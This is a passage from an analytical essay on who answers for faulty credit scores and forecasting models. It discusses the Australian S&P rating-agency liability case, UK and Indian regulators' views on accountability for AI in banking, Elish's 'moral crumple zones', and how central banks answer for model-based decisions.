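The second precedent also concerns CPDOs. The Dutch bank ABN Amro arranged an issue called Rembrandt notes. It hired Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate them so that potential investors would have an expert opinion on their creditworthiness, according to Veeriah in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No. 5)*. S&P gave them its top rating, AAA. Local councils in the Australian state of New South Wales bought the notes through their financial adviser between November 2006 and June 2007. The notes then fell to less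 than 10% of what the councils had paid, as Greenacre and O'Connor report in *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency*.

Rating agencies had long maintained that they offer opinions, not investment advice, and so are not liable for them (Euromoney's *Australian CPDO court ruling unlikely to inflict wider damage on rating industry* calls this one of their fundamental beliefs). SCHUFA said much the same about its scores. On 5 November 2012, Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court of Australia ruled that S&P had been negligent and had misled investors. Jones Day's *Australian Federal Court Paves the Way for Actions against Financial Product Ratings* (2012) describes this as the first known decision of its type in the common-law world. CMS's *Australian Court orders rating agency to pay damages for misleading investors* reports that the court ordered S&P and ABN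 Amro to pay A$30 million in damages. Three appeal judges unanimously upheld her ruling in 2014, in ABN AMRO v Bathurst, which Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) summarizes.

S&P was liable because of how it had arrived at its rating, not simply because a highly rated investment had failed. Even if a perfect model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 1% chance of default, about ten of them should default. Mondaq's *Rating agencies on notice after court finds S&P liable for investor losses* explains that the court held that an agency may owe investors a duty of care if it has no reasonable basis for a rating or uses a significantly flawed method. Jagot also did not accept that the global financial crisis was the real cause of the councils' losses, according to extracts from her judgment on the blog North Coast Voices, *In which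 Standard & Poors, ABN Amro and Local Government Financial Services* (2012). A vendor therefore cannot count on avoiding liability by blaming a recession for its score's failure.

The councils had the right to refuse the notes, but they had no practical way to check the rating. Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* quotes the appeal court as saying that their officers "could never have asked the right questions". The court did not treat the councils' formal authority as a reason to leave them with the loss. S&P's liability did not excuse the arranging bank or the councils' adviser, because Jagot found that they had misled the councils too.

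The precedent has limits for lending. CMS's *Financial lines* suggests that a duty of care is much harder to establish if investors can assess the risk themselves or pay someone to, or if the product is fairly simple. A bank that buys credit scores has validators to test them, so a court would probably expect the bank to ask the right questions. Its claim against the vendor would then depend mostly on their contract. In 2014 the case was still the only one of its kind in the common-law world, according to CLMR's *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*.

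The councils lost money because they relied on the rating themselves, but in the baker's case it was the bank that relied on the score. She would therefore probably need another legal basis for a claim against the vendor, such as the data-protection law that German borrowers have used against SCHUFA.

### The bank answers, but who in the bank?

Regulators have mostly settled that a bank cannot blame its model for a decision. On 11 August 2026, Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India, told bankers in Mumbai, "We cannot say that it is the model that decided it." He said ultimate responsibility for a bank's decision lies with the bank, not with the vendor or the algorithm, according to ETV Bharat's *RBI Guv Asks Banks To Build Meaningful Human Oversight, Not Blame AI* (2026). He also wanted each bank's board to approve a policy that makes people accountable for the results of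 AI, not just for buying it.

Malhotra's statement comes from a speech and is not a rule, but it takes the right approach for customers. A refused borrower can complain to her bank without first finding out whose software made the mistake or getting caught in an argument between the bank and the vendor about who caused it. The bank can pursue the vendor afterwards. But the statement does not settle which person inside the bank has to answer, so it could easily leave nobody in particular responsible.

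Under Britain's senior managers regime, firms allocate responsibility for their regulated activities to individual senior managers, who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail financial* (2026) explains. Regulators can penalize a manager personally if the firm broke a rule in her area and she failed to take those steps, but not merely because a model was wrong. If a lender's model starts to underestimate defaults, for example, the head of lending has a good defence if she commissioned tests, read the results and restricted the model, but not if she signed the approval without reading it.

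It can still be hard to identify the responsible manager. The head of lending uses the score, the chief risk officer's staff validate it, and the chief operating officer's department buys the software. If a fault in a data feed makes the score wrong, each can plausibly blame another. The PRA, Britain's banking supervisor, asks banks to put a senior manager in charge of model risk as a whole, but that person does not approve loans.

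#### Parliament's criticism and the replies

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee, which scrutinizes the finance ministry and the financial regulators for the House of Commons, published its *15th Report* (2026) on AI in finance. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *Senior managers liable under UK regulatory regime decisions made AI*, the committee concluded that the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers, were not doing enough to manage the risks. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that legal experts wanted the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for failings in AI.

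Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) describes the replies the authorities gave in April. The Bank of England denied that it was waiting to see what happened, and pointed to its existing principles for managing models, which it planned to build on. The Treasury expected to decide during 2026 which suppliers to designate first as "critical third parties", a status the committee wanted for the major AI and cloud providers. Designation would make some vendors answer directly to regulators, but it addresses the risk to the financial system when many firms depend on one supplier, so it would not give the baker's bank a more accurate score.

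The FCA's Mills Review, published in July, looks ahead to AI in retail finance in 2030 and distinguishes five roles for the human, listed in Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. An "operator" gets help from AI on request, a "collaborator" plans and acts with it, and a "consultant" gives guidance while AI leads. An "approver" signs off key steps that AI has prepared, and an "observer" only monitors it. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review judged that the senior managers regime works well at the first three levels, and no respondent wanted to change the regime's basic model of accountability. The regime comes under pressure at the last two levels, where it becomes hard to show that a human has meaningful control, according to *Mills Review findings*, a summary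 by the AI vendor Aveni.

A credit committee that reads a memo drafted by AI could be at either end of this scale. Members who question the memo, call the customer and change the terms are collaborating with the system, while members who accept almost everything it drafts are approvers. The procedure manual may be the same in both cases. To know whether it is in the range where the regime works well, a bank therefore has to find out how much influence the model has, which its organization chart does not show.

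On 19 October the FCA published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. They cover tools that staff use to support their decisions (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026), so they apply to advisory models. Some firms had introduced AI before deciding who was responsible for it. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to challenge decisions, and adding controls later left gaps in accountability (National Law Review, *AI in UK Financial Services*). The FCA expects firms to be able to explain who oversees their models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for them (Mondaq, *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

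None of this adds a new rule. According to the Bank of England's *FS2/23*, respondents to a consultation told regulators in 2023 that existing governance and the senior managers regime were sufficient. They may be right about the structure, but the regime depends on what "reasonable steps" means, which CMS's *The Mills Review* describes as an open question. A manager cannot know in advance whether reading a vendor's summary is enough or whether she has to pay for an independent test. Until regulators explain this or bring a case, managers will probably do too much or too little, depending on how cautious they are.

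### The last human in the chain

Making a person responsible can also be unfair. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system for failures that person could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

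One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the level in a crucial tank, and the gauge they relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored earlier problems with the filters. Newspapers still reported the accident mainly as human error. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. American rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Elish writes that although control "has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

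A loan officer can be blamed for errors in a score she cannot inspect. She has forty files to clear, and the bank's policy states that she makes the decision. If the score turns out to be wrong, her signature is on every refusal. Her manager may even believe that she is at fault, because people who know the score was wrong can easily think she should have noticed. Green has the same worry about junior officials who have to supervise government algorithms.

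Elish's evidence is mainly about whom the American public blames, and she does not claim that courts reach the same conclusions. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of them. Faults in credit models also tend to emerge slowly, so a serious investigation has a good chance of considering causes other than the loan officer.

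Neither rating case produced a moral crumple zone. Moody's dismissed managers who had known about the error and could have acted on it, and the Australian courts held the suppliers responsible, not the council officers. But those cases involved large sums, a major newspaper, a regulator and years of litigation. Hardly anyone will investigate a refused loan of €80,000 so thoroughly, and people may look no further than the easy explanation that the officer made a mistake.

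#### Why responsibility should not be divided

The case for holding one party fully responsible is that it gives that party a reason to test the model. Suppose a failure of a bank's credit model would cost €10 million, and a proper test costs €200,000 and reduces the chance of failure from 8% to 3%. The test reduces the expected loss by €500,000, so a bank that would bear the whole loss should pay for the test. If the bank, the vendor and a consultant would each bear a third of the loss, the test would save each of them only about €167,000, less than the €200,000 it costs. They could share the bill, but each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

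Blaming the loan officer is worse still, because she cannot order a test of the model and the people who can then have less to lose. Elish's worry and the argument for undivided responsibility therefore support much the same rule: hold responsible whoever has the power to test, restrict or stop the model. In a bank, that is usually a senior executive. Regulation Tomorrow reports the Mills Review's view that naming such a person can be an important safeguard against firms pursuing growth through AI without adequate oversight.

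The calculation includes only losses that the responsible party would bear. If €8 million of the €10 million fell on applicants whom the model wrongly refused, the test would save the bank only €100,000, so the bank would not pay for it. Naming an executive does little to change this unless applicants can claim compensation or a supervisor can impose a penalty that reflects their losses.

An executive can also be a crumple zone. If a vendor will not let her staff examine its model, she may be answerable for something she controls little more than the officer does. She can refuse to buy the model before signing the contract, but rejecting it is harder once the bank's whole lending process depends on it. A nervous executive may also pass the risk down by requiring officers to certify that they have "independently reviewed" every score, without giving them any more time or information to do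 so.

### Committees that set interest rates

Monetary policy committees answer publicly, mostly for inflation. When British inflation misses its 2% target by more than one percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the bank intends to do. Indian law requires the Reserve Bank of India to explain itself to the government if inflation stays outside its permitted range for three quarters in a row. Neither duty specifically requires the central bank to say which models its committee relied on or who had tested them.

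Results are a poor way to find out whether a model's advice was faulty. The typical error in the ECB staff's year-ahead projections of headline inflation, as noted earlier, was 1.65 percentage points. Suppose a fault in a model made every such projection 0.3 points too low, and that the errors would otherwise have averaged zero. The typical error would rise to √(1.65² + 0.3²), or 1.68 points. A parliament would not notice that increase, although a projection 0.3 points too low could easily change a close vote on interest rates.

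The other kinds of accountability add little. A mortgage holder has no individual remedy, and no outside supervisor inspects the models. Courts can review whether a central bank has stayed within its powers, but they leave it wide discretion over economic judgements. In its 2018 ruling on the ECB's bond purchases, the CJEU looked for manifest errors and expected the bank to examine the relevant facts carefully and give adequate reasons. A committee that relied on an untested forecast might fall short of that standard, but a court would first have to find out.

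That leaves parliament, whose Treasury Committee questions members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee about their decisions. However, the Treasury Committee's inquiry into AI was about financial firms and their regulators. Only one of the Bank's points that Regulation Tomorrow summarizes concerns the Bank's own use of AI. It says the Bank uses AI where appropriate to support its own capabilities. Members of parliament could ask for more without becoming forecasters. For example, they could ask who outside the forecasting team last tested the main models, what faults that person found, and what the Monetary Policy Committee did differently as a result.

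Elish's worry applies more to some members of such a committee than to others. A governor is the last human in the chain, but she can hire staff, replace a model or commission a review, as the Bank of England did with Bernanke. A part-time outside member has an equal vote but much less control over how the staff prepare the forecast. If she endorses a forecast that fails because of a coding error, the public record will show her vote but not how little chance she had of finding the error. She needs the right to request tests and see the results, because otherwise she is answering for work she cannot check.

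A central bank can also make the opposite mistake of blaming the model. "The forecast was wrong" correctly explains many policy errors, but it can leave nobody responsible for relying on the forecast. Malhotra's rule for commercial banks would rule out this excuse if central banks applied it to themselves. They could make one senior official outside the forecasting department accountable for testing the models, while the committee remains accountable for how it uses them.

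A central bank would face a harder problem than Moody's did if its staff discovered, two months after a rate rise, that a model error had added half a point to the inflation forecast. Moody's committee should not have considered the company's reputation, but a central bank's policy works partly through its reputation, because people who trust it to control inflation set prices and wages accordingly. Its officials could sincerely conclude that announcing the error would do more harm than good. They would also be protecting themselves, and might struggle to separate the two motives. A rule requiring the bank to disclose any error above a certain size, applied by someone outside the committee, would take that decision away from them. The bank would have to adopt the rule before it found such an error, when nobody knew whose vote disclosure would embarrass.
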